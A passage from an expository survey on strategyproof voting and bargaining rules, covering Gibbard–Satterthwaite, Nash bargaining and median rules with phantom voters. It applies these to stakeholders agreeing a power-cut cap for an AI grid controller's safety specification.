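For larger groups, suppose the theorem holds with one fewer stakeholder, and require the trust and the operator to submit the same ranking. The resulting smaller rule is still strategyproof, because if the pair could gain by switching together from their true ranking to a false one, at least one of them would gain by switching alone, either before or after the other had switched. The smaller rule therefore has a dictator, which is either the pair or another stakeholder.

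Suppose the dictator is somebody else, such as the households' association, and ranks a first. Then a wins whenever the trust and the operator submit the same ranking. Now suppose another option, b, wins when their rankings differ. If the trust prefers b to a, then an operator that shared the trust's ranking would get a by reporting it truthfully, but could get b by submitting the operator's original ranking instead. If the trust prefers a to b, it could get a by copying the operator's ranking. In either case somebody could gain by lying, so b cannot win, and the association dictates the original rule too.

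Suppose instead that the dictator is the pair, so that the trust and the operator get their favourite whenever their rankings match. The two-stakeholder argument relied only on this property, so for any fixed reports from the others, one of the two is a dictator. The same one must dictate whatever the others report, because if the association were able to transfer power from the trust to the operator by changing its reported ranking, it could gain by doing so when it preferred the operator's favourite to the trust's.

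Designers can test whether a rule is strategyproof by checking a related property, monotonicity. Demuynck shows that under a strategyproof rule, the winner still wins after ballots change if every stakeholder still ranks it above all the options they ranked below it before. The points system fails this test. When the trust submits 1, 10, 4, the 1-hour cap wins. When the trust submits 1, 4, 10 instead, the 4-hour cap wins, even though the trust still ranks the 1-hour cap first. Any such failure means that some stakeholder, with some true ranking, would gain by misreporting it.

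### Do these conditions hold for a safety specification?

A cap in whole hours from 0 to 30 gives 31 possible outcomes. The organisers could instead put a single proposal to a yes-or-no vote, where honesty is optimal, but whoever chooses the proposal gains much of the power over the result. If the stakeholders choose it together, the procedure as a whole again has three or more possible outcomes.

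The condition that people may submit any ranking is more open to question. The trust's false ranking, 1, 10, 4, is impossible for anyone with single-peaked preferences over the cap, and a rule that could rely on such preferences would escape the theorem. But the proof does not need every ranking. Bandhu and Kumar's argument works if, for any two options, a person may rank either one first and the other second. With 31 caps, 930 of the about 8 × 10³³ possible rankings can be enough. Single-peaked preferences escape the theorem because they rule out some of these pairs. For example, nobody with such preferences can rank 1 hour first and 10 hours second when 4 hours is also an option.

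Real stakeholders may not have such simple preferences, even over a single number. For example, a hospital that must buy more generators under any cap above 2 hours might prefer a 10-hour cap to a 4-hour one because electricity would be cheaper. Most specifications also cover several quantities at once, such as hours without power, risk of injury and cost. Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that when the possible outcomes span at least two dimensions, the dictatorship result still holds even if preferences must be continuous and convex, which rules out most odd rankings. Designers therefore need a good reason to believe that preferences have a special structure.

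The theorem also assumes that the rule returns one definite outcome and involves no payments. A gatekeeper needs a definite specification to check a system against. Payments can make honesty worthwhile, but consultations do not usually charge people for their answers. Finally, the theorem uses a strict standard, under which honesty must be each stakeholder's best choice whatever the others report. A designer may reasonably accept a weaker one.

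### Scores, approvals and longer procedures

Replacing rankings with scores, approvals or several rounds of bargaining does not avoid the theorem. Gibbard's 1973 result covers any "game form", a procedure in which each participant chooses from a set of actions and the chosen actions together determine an outcome. If at least three outcomes are possible and every participant always has an action that is best whatever the others do, one participant can force any of those outcomes. Vlek (2009) sets out the proof in *Allan Gibbard*. If everyone has a best action for each ranking they might hold, a rule could ask for their rankings and carry out those actions for them, as in the revelation principle. That rule would be strategyproof, so it would have a dictator, who would also control the original procedure.

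Approval voting illustrates this. Each stakeholder approves as many caps as it likes, the cap with the most approvals wins, and ties go to the stricter cap. The trust, which prefers 1 hour to 4 and 4 to 10, could approve only the 1-hour cap or both 1 and 4 hours. Neither ballot misstates its order of preference. If the association approves 1 and 4 hours and the operator approves 4 and 10, the trust should approve only 1 hour, because this creates a tie that the 1-hour cap wins. But if the association approves 4 and 10 hours and the operator approves only 10, the trust should approve 1 and 4, which makes the cap 4 hours instead of 10. The trust therefore has to guess how the others will vote to choose between two truthful ballots.

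Scores give stakeholders more ways to misreport than rankings do, since stakeholders can exaggerate the strength of their preferences as well as change their order. *Strategyproof Mechanisms*, an introduction to the subject on the online forum LessWrong, points out that asking about strength of preference also adds to the number of types a mechanism has to handle.

### Letting chance decide

Lotteries partly avoid this result. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied rules that turn rankings into a probability for each option. He called such a rule strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever utilities underlie their ranking. He proved that every strategyproof rule of this type is a random mixture of rules in which only one voter can affect the result and rules in which only two fixed options can ever win.

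In one of Gibbard's examples, people submit their ballots, two options are drawn from a hat, and a majority vote on those ballots decides between them. In the grid example, honest rankings would give the 4-hour cap a two-thirds chance of winning and the 1-hour cap one-third. If the trust submitted 1, 10, 4, it would make the 10-hour cap beat the 4-hour cap and gain nothing in the other two contests, so it would do better to be honest.

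This rule can choose an option even when everyone prefers another. Suppose the organisers add caps of 20 and 30 hours, which all three stakeholders like less than 10 hours. One draw in ten will pair the two new caps, and one of them must then win. A designer could forbid such choices. Hugo Sonnenschein pointed out that, with three or more options, this leaves only random dictatorship, in which the organisers draw one stakeholder at random and adopt that stakeholder's favourite. The probabilities of being drawn are fixed in advance, and must be equal if the stakeholders are to be treated equally.

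For the grid, this means a one-in-three chance each of a 1-hour, a 4-hour and a 10-hour cap. Everyone might prefer a compromise. Suppose the trust and the operator each value their favourite cap at 1, the 4-hour cap at 0.6 and their least preferred cap at 0. The lottery gives each of them an expected value of (1 + 0.6 + 0)/3, or about 0.53, so both would rather have 4 hours for certain. So would the association, because 4 hours is its favourite. Gibbard proved that a strategyproof rule can avoid all such losses only by having an ordinary dictator. He considered the whole class of mixtures grossly defective for making community decisions.

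Random dictatorship is even harder to defend for a safety specification than for an election. Any stakeholder who might be drawn could set the cap alone, however extreme its demands. If the operator won the draw, the verifier could certify a controller against a 10-hour cap that two of the three parties opposed. Giving each stakeholder an equal chance also fails to account for a hospital that depends on the result far more than the others do.

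Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the mixture result to procedures in which people do more than submit rankings, provided that each person has finitely many possible actions. In 1980 Aanund Hylland showed that a strategyproof rule that asks for numerical utilities must also be a random dictatorship if it respects unanimous first choices. Allowing people to report indifference gives the rule slightly more freedom. If the trust is indifferent between 1 and 2 hours, for example, the association can choose between them without giving anyone a reason to lie. But according to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), the only reasonable strategyproof lotteries are "weak" random dictatorships, in which the stakeholder drawn always gets one of its favourites.

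### Choosing a set of permitted options

A rule could also return several options. The rules that Dong and colleagues propose for ARIA's programme do this, permitting a set of actions from which an AI system may later choose. A theorem by John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz covers such rules. When voters rank three or more options, any rule that returns a non-empty set of winners has at least one of these features:

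- it treats some voters differently from others;
- some option can never be among the winners;
- the winners always include every voter's favourite; or
- some voter can gain by misreporting, if they judge a set by its best member (an optimist) or by its worst member (a pessimist).

Always including every stakeholder's favourite would defeat the purpose of a safety specification, because a single stakeholder could get any option permitted. The disapproval veto core has the last feature, as the earlier example shows. The first voter reduced the permitted set from a and b to a alone by misreporting. A pessimist with the same preferences, worried that the system might choose b, would gain by doing the same.

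It is natural to be pessimistic about an AI system that may take any permitted action. But a stakeholder that knows how the system chooses will consider the action it will finally take, not just the set of permitted actions. In his 1973 paper, Gibbard argued that we can't sensibly ask whether people can manipulate a rule that allows ties without considering how ties are broken. For a grid controller, the equivalent of a tie-breaking rule is the way it selects from the permitted set.

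### Rewarding honesty on average

The theorem guarantees only that a profitable lie exists for some combination of rankings. If the trust knew the other two rankings, it could gain by lying under the points system in only 4 of the 36 combinations those rankings could form. In three of these, it would submit 1, 10, 4. In the fourth, both other parties rank the caps 10, 4, 1, and the trust could lower the cap from 10 hours to 4 by ranking 4 hours first.

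Bayesian incentive compatibility relies on stakeholders usually not knowing this much. If the trust considers all 36 combinations equally likely, an honest ranking gets it the 1-hour cap in 25 of them, 4 hours in 8 and 10 hours in 3. Submitting 1, 10, 4 also gets it the 1-hour cap in 25 cases, but 4 hours in 3 and 10 hours in 8. On average the lie leaves the trust worse off, and none of its other false rankings does better than honesty. The points system still fails the Bayesian test for some stakeholders. A stakeholder that ranks the caps 4, 1, 10 but barely prefers 1 hour to 10 would gain slightly by submitting 4, 10, 1, because its favourite would then win in 22 cases instead of 21.

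A better-informed trust has more reason to lie. Suppose it knows that the operator's order is 10, 4, 1 and that the association's first choice is 4 hours, but is unsure of the association's second choice. Let p be the probability that this second choice is 1 hour, and let v be the value of the 4-hour cap to the trust, on a scale from 0 for 10 hours to 1 for 1 hour. If the association's second choice is 1 hour, submitting 1, 10, 4 moves the cap from 4 hours to 1 and gains the trust 1 − v. If it is 10 hours, the same lie moves the cap from 4 hours to 10 and costs the trust v. The lie pays on average when

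p(1 − v) > (1 − p)v,

which simplifies to p > v. If the 4-hour cap is worth 0.6 to the trust, the trust should lie once it is more than 60 per cent sure of the association's second choice. Organisations that negotiate with one another every year could easily be that confident.

Designers would thus have to know what stakeholders believe about one another. In 2004, Dipjyoti Majumdar and Arunava Sen studied rules under which honesty is best on average for every set of utilities consistent with a person's ranking. They showed that many reasonable rules meet this condition when people believe all rankings are equally likely. They also showed that for almost all other beliefs under which people's rankings are independent, any rule that meets the condition and respects unanimity is dictatorial.

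### Tolerating small gains

If a rule turns rankings into a single definite outcome, a designer can't avoid the problem by requiring only that no one gains much by lying. For any such rule that has no dictator and meets the theorem's other conditions, the theorem guarantees a case where someone can lie to change the result from a to b, which they prefer. The ranking doesn't limit how much they prefer b, so on a scale from 0 to 1 they might value b at nearly 1 and a at nearly 0.

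Chance can limit the gain from lying. If the organisers used the points system one time in ten and random dictatorship the rest of the time, nobody could gain more than 0.1 on the same scale by lying. But nine times in ten, the cap would be the favourite of one stakeholder drawn at random. The trust would still have a reason to submit 1, 10, 4, because its first choice would be unchanged and random dictatorship depends only on first choices.

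More is possible with many participants. Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, proposed a condition between strategyproofness and Bayesian incentive compatibility. It assumes that each participant regards the others' reports as independent draws from one distribution in which every report is possible. A mechanism is strategyproof in the large if, for every such distribution, the most a participant could expect to gain by lying shrinks toward zero as the number of participants grows.

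Auctions of many identical items show the difference. If all winners pay the same market-clearing price, one bidder among thousands can hardly affect that price, so bidding honestly is close to optimal. If winners instead pay what they bid, bidders gain by bidding below their true value, however many people take part. The Boston mechanism for school places also rewards misreporting in large markets, because a popular school can fill up with first choices in a large city just as it can in a small town.

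This condition helps little when a few organisations set the specification. Suppose five delegations vote between two caps, and each is equally likely to support either one. A delegation decides the result when the other four split evenly, which happens 37.5 per cent of the time. A voter facing 10,000 others would be decisive about 0.8 per cent of the time. The delegations' reports also aren't independent draws from a distribution, since their staff know one another and may have read one another's submissions. Surveying thousands of households instead of asking their association would give each household less reason to answer strategically, but there would still be only one network operator.

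## Misreporting in a bargain over the specification

The hospital trust, the households' association and the network operator could bargain instead of voting. The best-known bargaining solution of the kind ARIA asked for is John Nash's, published in 1950. It picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. Together, these fallbacks are called the disagreement point.

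Suppose the trust and the association have to divide a reserve of emergency power of size 1. The trust receives x and the association receives 1 − x. If u and v are their utilities, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities without an agreement, the formula chooses x to maximise

(u(x) − d₁)(v(1 − x) − d₂)

among the divisions that leave neither party worse off than disagreement. If each party's utility equals its share, and neither gets anything without an agreement, the product is x(1 − x) and each party gets half.

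According to Kıbrıs's (2008) survey, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Nash offered the formula to describe how rational negotiators would settle. Others use it to prescribe a fair compromise, as an arbitrator might. An arbitrator usually has to take u, v, d₁ and d₂ from the parties' own reports.

### Hiding caution

Suppose the trust's true utility is √x, while the association's still equals its share. A quarter of the reserve is then worth half as much to the trust as the whole, perhaps because the first units would keep intensive care running and the last would light the car park. The trust is risk-averse, since it would be as happy with a guaranteed quarter as with a coin toss between everything and nothing.

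If both are honest, the formula maximises √x(1 − x) and the trust gets 1/3. If the trust hides its caution by saying that its utility equals its share, it gets 1/2.

The formula penalises caution because it compares percentage changes in utility. When each party has half, moving a hundredth of the reserve from the trust to the association raises the association's utility by 2 per cent and lowers the trust's by about 1 per cent. The product of the two utilities therefore keeps rising until the trust's share falls to a third.

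Other formulas have the same weakness. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. In this example an honest trust gets 0.38, so it loses less by being cautious, but it could still get 0.5 by lying. In 1981 Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved that under either rule a bargainer does better against a more risk-averse opponent, as long as the agreements themselves involve no risk.

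This result requires the opponent to be more averse to every risk. Rausser and Simon (2016) showed in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* that, for any given bargainer, they could construct another who is more averse to almost every risk and yet gets better terms against every opponent. The exceptions are gambles that might end with the talks breaking down or with a deal nearly as bad. The trust therefore has most to gain by hiding its fear of ending up with little or nothing.

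### Inflated fallbacks and invented red lines

A false fallback is a simpler lie. Let both utilities equal the parties' shares again, and suppose the trust claims that it could secure 0.4 without an agreement, when in fact it would get nothing. The formula now maximises (x − 0.4)(1 − x), and the trust's share rises from 0.5 to 0.7. In general,

x = (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2,

so each extra unit of claimed fallback brings the trust half a unit of reserve.

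If the association also claims 0.4, the lies cancel out and each party gets half. But the trust could do better still if it knew the association's claim in advance. Its best reply to a claim of 0.4 is 0.6, which leaves the association with exactly the 0.4 it said it could get elsewhere. If the trust claimed 0.61, the two fallbacks would add up to more than the whole reserve, and no division would satisfy both parties. Any pair of claims that adds up to 1 is an equilibrium, in which neither party can gain by changing its claim alone. The parties are then demanding shares and hoping the demands are compatible. Unless an arbitrator can check the claimed fallbacks against evidence, the formula does little to settle who gets what.

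An invented red line works differently because it restricts the shares that the formula can select. If the trust says that it can accept nothing below 0.8, only shares from 0.8 upwards remain. The product x(1 − x) is largest at the bottom of that range, so the trust gets 0.8. If the association also invents a red line of 0.3, no division satisfies both, and neither party gets any of the reserve, although each would have gained from almost any division of it.

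Modest red lines have no effect under Nash's formula. If the trust insists on at least 0.4, it still gets 0.5, because removing losing options does not change the outcome. Nash made this property one of his axioms. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lacks it, so even a red line at 0.3 raises the trust's share from 0.5 to about 0.59, by lowering the association's maximum possible share from 1 to 0.7. An arbitrator who worries about invented red lines therefore has some reason to prefer Nash's formula, although it gives no protection against red lines above 0.5.

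### When both sides misreport

Economists have studied what happens when every party misreports its utility as profitably as it can. Kıbrıs gives an example in which the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff, and the same numbers fit the emergency reserve. The table shows the trust's share when each party may report either a linear utility, equal to its share, or a utility equal to the square root of its share.

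| Trust's report | Association reports linear | Association reports square root |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Square root | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The trust does better with the linear report in both columns, and by symmetry so does the association. In *Distortion of Preferences and the Nash Theory of Bargaining* (1979), Crawford and Varian proved a general version of this. They assumed that everyone knows how the parties rank the possible agreements and that neither party may report a risk-loving utility. Each party's best report under Nash's formula is then the least cautious one allowed, whatever the other reports. If the parties are dividing a single good, they split it equally.

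The formula was supposed to respond to the parties' reports, but the equal split ignores differences in their attitudes to risk. The lie may also hurt the party that was honest all along. The association's true utility is linear, so it has no risk aversion to conceal, yet its share falls from 2/3 to 1/2 when the trust lies.

The result also depends on the ban on risk-loving reports. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, lifted the ban and assumed that a coin toss would award everything to one party if the parties claimed too much for the formula to handle. The trust can then get any share from 1/4 to 1/2 in equilibria where the parties reach an agreement. For example, the association could pretend to enjoy gambling by reporting a utility of 1 − √(1 − s) for a share s, which would win it 3/4 instead of 2/3 against an honest trust. There are also equilibria in which both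 parties claim too much and the outcome is settled by the coin toss. Whoever can commit to a report first has the advantage, because the other must adapt to it. An arbitrator can forbid risk-loving reports, but parties that negotiate without one can still make them.

If there are several goods to divide, and the parties can lie about which of them they prefer, no report is best in all circumstances. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) considers a class of rules that includes those of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky. It compares the results of misreporting under these rules with a market in which the two parties have equal budgets and buy what they truly prefer at prices that clear the market. Any division that this market could produce is also an equilibrium of the game in which they misreport, so lying can lead to a division that many people would call fair.

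A safety specification is closer to a public good, because the same one applies to everyone. In *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002), the parties bargain over how much of a public good to produce and how to share the cost. The counterpart of Sobel's market is a Lindahl allocation, in which each party pays its own price per unit and all of them want the same amount at those prices. The trust might pay more than the association for each extra unit of reserve capacity because it values reliability more. Every Lindahl allocation is an equilibrium of the misreporting game. These are the only equilibria if all parties report linear utilities and each prefers any mixture of money and the public good to any outcome that leaves it without one of them.

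Kıbrıs found that without that last assumption, there are equilibria where another outcome would make some party better off and none worse off. Either way, an equilibrium requires each party's lie to be the best reply to the others' lies. Parties negotiating their first specification may not know one another well enough to find one.

### Bargains that reward honesty

A designer could instead consider, from the start, only agreements that give nobody a reason to lie, as Myerson (1977) did in *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem*. In his example, which *On Arbitration for the Bayesian Collective Choice Problem* (Zeng, Ohnishi and colleagues, 1995) sets out in detail, two parties may share the cost of a $100 project. Everyone knows that the project is worth $90 to the second party, but only the first party knows whether it is worth $90 or $30 to the first party.

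If the arbitrator knew the truth, Nash's formula would divide the surplus equally. A first party that valued the project at $90 would pay $50, and one that valued it at $30 would pay $20. But then a first party with the higher value would claim the lower one and gain $70 instead of $40.

Myerson's solution maximises a version of the Nash product that counts each possible type of each party, weighted by its probability, among rules under which honesty is best on average and every type expects to gain at least as much as it would without an agreement. If the two values are equally likely, a first party that reports $90 pays $54 and the project always goes ahead, while one that reports $30 pays nothing but the project goes ahead only 40 per cent of the time. A first party whose true value is $90 therefore gains $36 by reporting honestly and an average of $36 (40 per cent of $90) by reporting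 $30, so it has no incentive to lie.

The loss occurs when the lower value is the true one. The project is then worth $120 to the two parties together and costs $100, yet they abandon it 60 per cent of the time. If they built it every time, a party with the higher value would have an incentive to report the lower one.

Zeng and colleagues also object that a party to such a bargain can lose in some cases, even though it gains on average. When the first party reports $30 and the project goes ahead, the second party pays $100 for something worth $90 to it. Zeng and colleagues argue that an arbitrator who imposes such losses will soon lose the parties' trust. They would require that, in every case, each party do at least as well as it would without an agreement. In *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, Myerson (1984) later replaced his formula with a set of solutions derived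 from three axioms, but kept the requirement that honesty be worthwhile.

### Why some good agreements must be lost

Abandoning some worthwhile projects might look like a peculiarity of Myerson's formula. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in a simple sale the problem arises whatever procedure the parties use. Suppose the trust owns a battery that the operator might buy, and each knows only what the battery is worth to itself. An ideal procedure would satisfy four conditions:

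- honesty is best on average for each party, if the other is honest;
- each party, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well as by refusing to take part;
- the sale goes ahead exactly when the battery is worth more to the buyer than to the seller; and
- no outsider contributes money.

No procedure can satisfy all four if the two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within some range, and the ranges overlap. By the revelation principle, extra rounds of offers and counter-offers would not help.

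Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the procedure makes a sale whenever the buyer values the battery more than the seller does. A buyer with value v then gets the battery with probability v, the chance that the seller values it less. If this buyer pretended that its value was slightly lower, say v − ε, it would get the expected gain of a buyer with that value, plus an extra ε each time it got the battery. To keep buyers honest, the expected gain must therefore rise with v at a rate equal to the probability of a sale. If a buyer with value 0 gains nothing, a buyer with value v must expect to gain v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers.

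Sellers could likewise pretend that the battery is worth more to them than it is, so they must also gain 1/6 on average if they are to report honestly. Together, the two parties need average gains of 1/3, but the sales create only 1/6. An outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

Without an outsider, the parties have to give up some sales. They do best by trading only when the battery is worth at least 1/4 more to the buyer than to the seller. Fewer sales mean fewer chances to profit from a lie, so a smaller reward is enough to keep the parties honest. The total reward required falls to 9/64, which is exactly the gain the remaining sales create. The parties lose about 44 per cent of the sales that would have benefited both of them, but only about 16 per cent of the potential gains, because the lost sales are the least valuable.

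A familiar kind of haggling achieves this. Each party names a price, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If the battery is worth 0.4 to the trust and 0.6 to the operator, the trust asks for about 0.52 and the operator offers about 0.48, so they fail to make a deal that would have helped them both, even though neither has made a mistake.

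The theorem has an exception when the possible values are few and far apart. If the battery is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4 to the seller, and equally likely to be worth 0 or 3 to the buyer, they can meet all four conditions by trading at a fixed price of 2 whenever both are willing. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that this arrangement stops working if the values have even a small chance of falling anywhere else in those ranges.

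Paying people to agree may also achieve less than the theory predicts. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012) reports an experiment in which buyers and sellers received a bonus for settling. A large enough bonus made honesty the best strategy whatever the other party did, but participants kept shading their bids.

### From a traded good to a shared specification

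A cap on power cuts differs from a battery in several ways, and they do not all make bargaining easier.

Agreements about AI safety usually involve risk, whereas the results in which a cautious party gains by hiding its caution assume that agreements are riskless. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that when an agreement might leave a party worse off than no agreement, greater risk aversion can get that party better terms, because it needs more compensation for the risk.

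For example, suppose the trust and the operator are dividing the benefits of a new AI controller. Nine times in ten the trust receives its share x, but one time in ten an accident costs it as much as the whole benefit. The operator always receives 1 − x. If the trust weighs gains and losses equally, its expected gain is 0.9x − 0.1 and Nash's formula gives it a share of about 0.56. If it claims that losses matter twice as much to it as gains, its reported gain is 0.9x − 0.2 and its share rises to about 0.61. In the same negotiation, the trust might play down its need for a minimum supply and exaggerate its fear of accidents. In Osborne's model, two bargainers with private information each wait for the other to give in, and one of them may have another reason to appear more risk-averse than it is.

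The right to refuse is also less secure than in the sale of a battery, which the seller can keep. The trust cannot leave the grid, and a regulator might impose a cap on an unwilling operator. If nobody may refuse, the conflict that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified disappears. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already designed procedures that make honest reporting each party's best choice on average and reach efficient outcomes without a subsidy. However, some parties may expect to do worse under these procedures than with no agreement, so a regulator who used one to prevent failed agreements would be imposing losses on somebody, possibly a hospital.

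These procedures, like the theorem about sales, also rely on payments. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that the parties can pay each other and care only about the average result. Neither assumption suits a public consultation with a hospital. Where money can't reward honesty, the specification has to provide the incentive, much as a lower chance of building the project deterred false claims in Myerson's example.

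The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the battery is worth to it, and that the two values are independent. But the value of a cap to the trust depends on facts that the operator may know better, such as how often the present software fails. Without these assumptions the proof no longer applies, but the trust now has to worry about why the operator would agree to a strict cap. An eager operator may know that the cap will be easy to meet, or may expect never to be held to it.

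Efficiency, honesty on average and voluntary participation can also be incompatible when the parties share the outcome. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Eric Maskin found this for public goods, which everyone consumes together, at least where the efficient amount of the good changes smoothly with people's preferences. People are tempted to understate the value of a public good and let others pay for it. But if nobody has to pay for a stricter cap, the trust is more likely to overstate the harm that power cuts cause.

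Failure to agree also has wider consequences here than in a sale, where the seller keeps the battery and only the two parties lose. If talks over the specification fail, the grid keeps its present software, and every household in the region is affected. Keeping that software may be cautious if the new controller is untested, but not if the old software's supplier is about to stop supporting it.

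## Thresholds and yes-or-no clauses: rules under which honesty is optimal

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not cover single-peaked preferences, which the three stakeholders in the grid example have. With such preferences, a stakeholder with ideal t prefers a cap x to a cap y whenever y < x ≤ t or t ≤ x < y. This definition doesn't determine which of two caps on opposite sides of the ideal the stakeholder prefers. The households' association, whose ideal is 4 hours, might prefer a cap of 1 hour to one of 7, or the reverse.

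Such preferences arise naturally when a stakeholder weighs two drawbacks, such as the harm from power cuts and the bill for reserve capacity. As the cap loosens, the harm may rise faster and faster while the bill falls more and more slowly. Their sum then has a single lowest point, which is the stakeholder's ideal.

With 31 possible caps, 2³⁰ rankings (about a billion) are single-peaked, according to the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022). That is far more than the 930 that can be enough to force a dictatorship, so whether honesty can be optimal without one depends on which rankings are possible, not on how many.

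### The mean and the median

Suppose the organisers set the cap at the mean of the three stated ideals. If everyone is honest, the cap is (1 + 4 + 10)/3 = 5 hours. The operator can raise the cap to its ideal of 10 by reporting 25. If the hospital trust and the association respond by reporting 0, the operator can bring the cap back to 10 by reporting 30. No party can then gain by changing only its own report.

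The median, the middle of the three numbers, is 4 hours. The operator would like a higher cap, but any report of 4 or more leaves the median at 4, and a report below 4 lowers it. The trust would like a lower cap, but any report up to 4 also leaves it at 4, and a higher one raises it. The association already gets the cap it wants.

The same argument works for any odd number of stakeholders. Let m be the median when a stakeholder with ideal t reports honestly, and suppose t is above m. Any other report at or above m leaves the median at m. A report below m either leaves the median unchanged or lowers it, and with single-peaked preferences every cap below m is worse for this stakeholder than m. If t is below m, the same reasoning applies in reverse. This holds whether or not the others are honest, so the median is strategyproof.

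The median also limits the damage from mistakes. Each stakeholder can move the cap only within the range of the other two reports. If the operator typed 30 instead of 10, the mean would rise to almost 12 hours, but the median would stay at 4. The association has more influence because its report is in the middle, so if it typed 14 instead of 4, the cap would rise to 10.

Honesty stops being optimal if preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose the trust prefers 10 hours to 4 because electricity would be cheaper. It can gain by reporting an ideal of 10, which moves the median from 4 to 10. The organisers can't prevent this by accepting only single-peaked ballots, because a ballot with an ideal of 10 hours can be single-peaked.

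### Fixed votes that build in caution

The median is one of a family of strategyproof rules that Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified. Suppose a rule treats n stakeholders equally and never picks a cap when they would all prefer another. Moulin proved that it is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences exactly when it has the form

c = median(x₁, …, xₙ, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁),

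where x₁ to xₙ are the reported ideals and the organisers fix α₁ to αₙ₋₁ in advance. These fixed votes are known as phantom voters. They also make the total number of votes odd, so the rule works for an even number of stakeholders. Moulin showed that groups cannot profit from these rules either, in the sense that no group can coordinate its reports so that every member gains. A side payment could change this, for example if the operator paid the association to report 10.

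The grid has three stakeholders and therefore two phantoms. The cap exceeds a given number of hours exactly when at least three of the five votes do, so the phantoms determine how many stakeholders must agree to loosen it.

| Phantom votes | Cap | Stakeholders who must want a looser cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 hour | All three |
| 0 and 2 | 2 hours | Two to go as far as 2 hours, all three to go further |
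| 0 and 30 | 4 hours | Two |
| 10 and 20 | 10 hours | One to go as far as 10 hours, two as far as 20, all three to go further |
| 30 and 30 | 10 hours | One |

Phantoms at 0 and 2 make the rule cautious, because two stakeholders can lower the cap below 2 hours but raising it above 2 hours requires all three. The strictest stakeholder can't force the cap below 2 hours alone.

A regulator might also want an absolute ceiling. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, describes a wider class of rules with n + 1 fixed votes, or phantoms, the smallest and largest of which limit the possible outcomes. With four phantoms at 0, 0, 5 and 5, the cap is the median of the three reports unless that exceeds 5 hours, in which case it is 5. Stakeholders who all want 8 hours would still get 5, which may be acceptable if the ceiling protects people who have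 no say in the specification.

The organisers can also give some stakeholders more power than others. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) gives the general formula for strategyproof rules that can return any cap and depend only on stated ideals:

c = min over all groups S of max(the highest report in S, β_S).

Here β_S is the strictest cap that group S can secure without help, and adding members to a group never makes this cap laxer. Suppose any two stakeholders can secure any cap they agree on, the trust alone can secure 2 hours, and neither of the others can secure anything alone. The trust's ideal is 1 hour, but the resulting cap is 2 hours because the trust needs an ally to get a stricter one. The trust can insist on 2 hours by itself, and it has no reason to invent a red line.

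Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, cite a rule of this kind used by the consortium of companies that ran Iran's oil production under a 1954 agreement. Each member voted for a total annual output, and its vote counted in proportion to its fixed share of production. The consortium adopted the highest output for which members holding at least 70 per cent of the shares had voted for that much or more.

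Stakeholders who understand these rules will argue about the phantoms and weights instead of lying about their ideals. A neutral-looking choice is to space the phantoms evenly, at 10 and 20 hours on a scale from 0 to 30. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) shows that even spacing gives the highest expected welfare of any strategyproof rule if each stakeholder's harm grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and their ideal, and ideals are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale.

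But with evenly spaced phantoms, the grid's cap is 10 hours, the same as the outcome of the contest over the mean. A result from a Russian school of control theory, described by Novikov (2026) in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, explains why: when people with single-peaked preferences manipulate a mean as best they can, the outcome equals the median of their true ideals and evenly spaced phantoms. The outcome also depends on the scale. If the scale ran only from 0 to 12 hours, the phantoms would be at 4 and 8 and the cap would be 4. An operator that wanted a lax cap could therefore argue for a longer scale and still report its ideal honestly.

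### The cost of ignoring intensity

The median gives the lowest total loss when each hour of distance from a stakeholder's ideal matters equally to everyone. If each hour counts as a loss of 1, a 4-hour cap gives the trust a loss of 3, the association 0 and the operator 6, for a total of 9.

Now suppose each hour costs the trust 10, because patients depend on the supply, while it still costs the others 1. The costs of the two strictest ideals are then:

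| Cap | Trust | Association | Operator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (the median) | 30 | 0 | 6 | 36 |
| 1 hour (the best cap) | 0 | 3 | 9 | 12 |

The median costs three times as much as the best cap, and this ratio can grow without limit. If each hour cost the trust 100, the median would cost 306 and the best cap would still cost 12.

The organisers could ask how much each hour matters, but using the answers would reward lies. Suppose a rule chose 1 hour when the trust gave each hour a weight of 10, and 4 hours when it gave each hour a weight of 1. A trust whose true weight was 1 would then report 10. Weymark shows that when preferences are single-peaked and a strategyproof rule can return every cap in a range, the rule must depend only on the stated ideals. Stakeholders can express intensity only if they have to give something up to do so, such as money or votes on other issues.

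What the organisers can do is choose the rule according to what they expect. If they always adopt the strictest report, the total cost in this example is 12 whether an hour costs the trust 1 or 10. The median costs 9 in the first case and 36 in the second. If p is the probability that an hour costs the trust 10, the strictest-report rule is cheaper on average when

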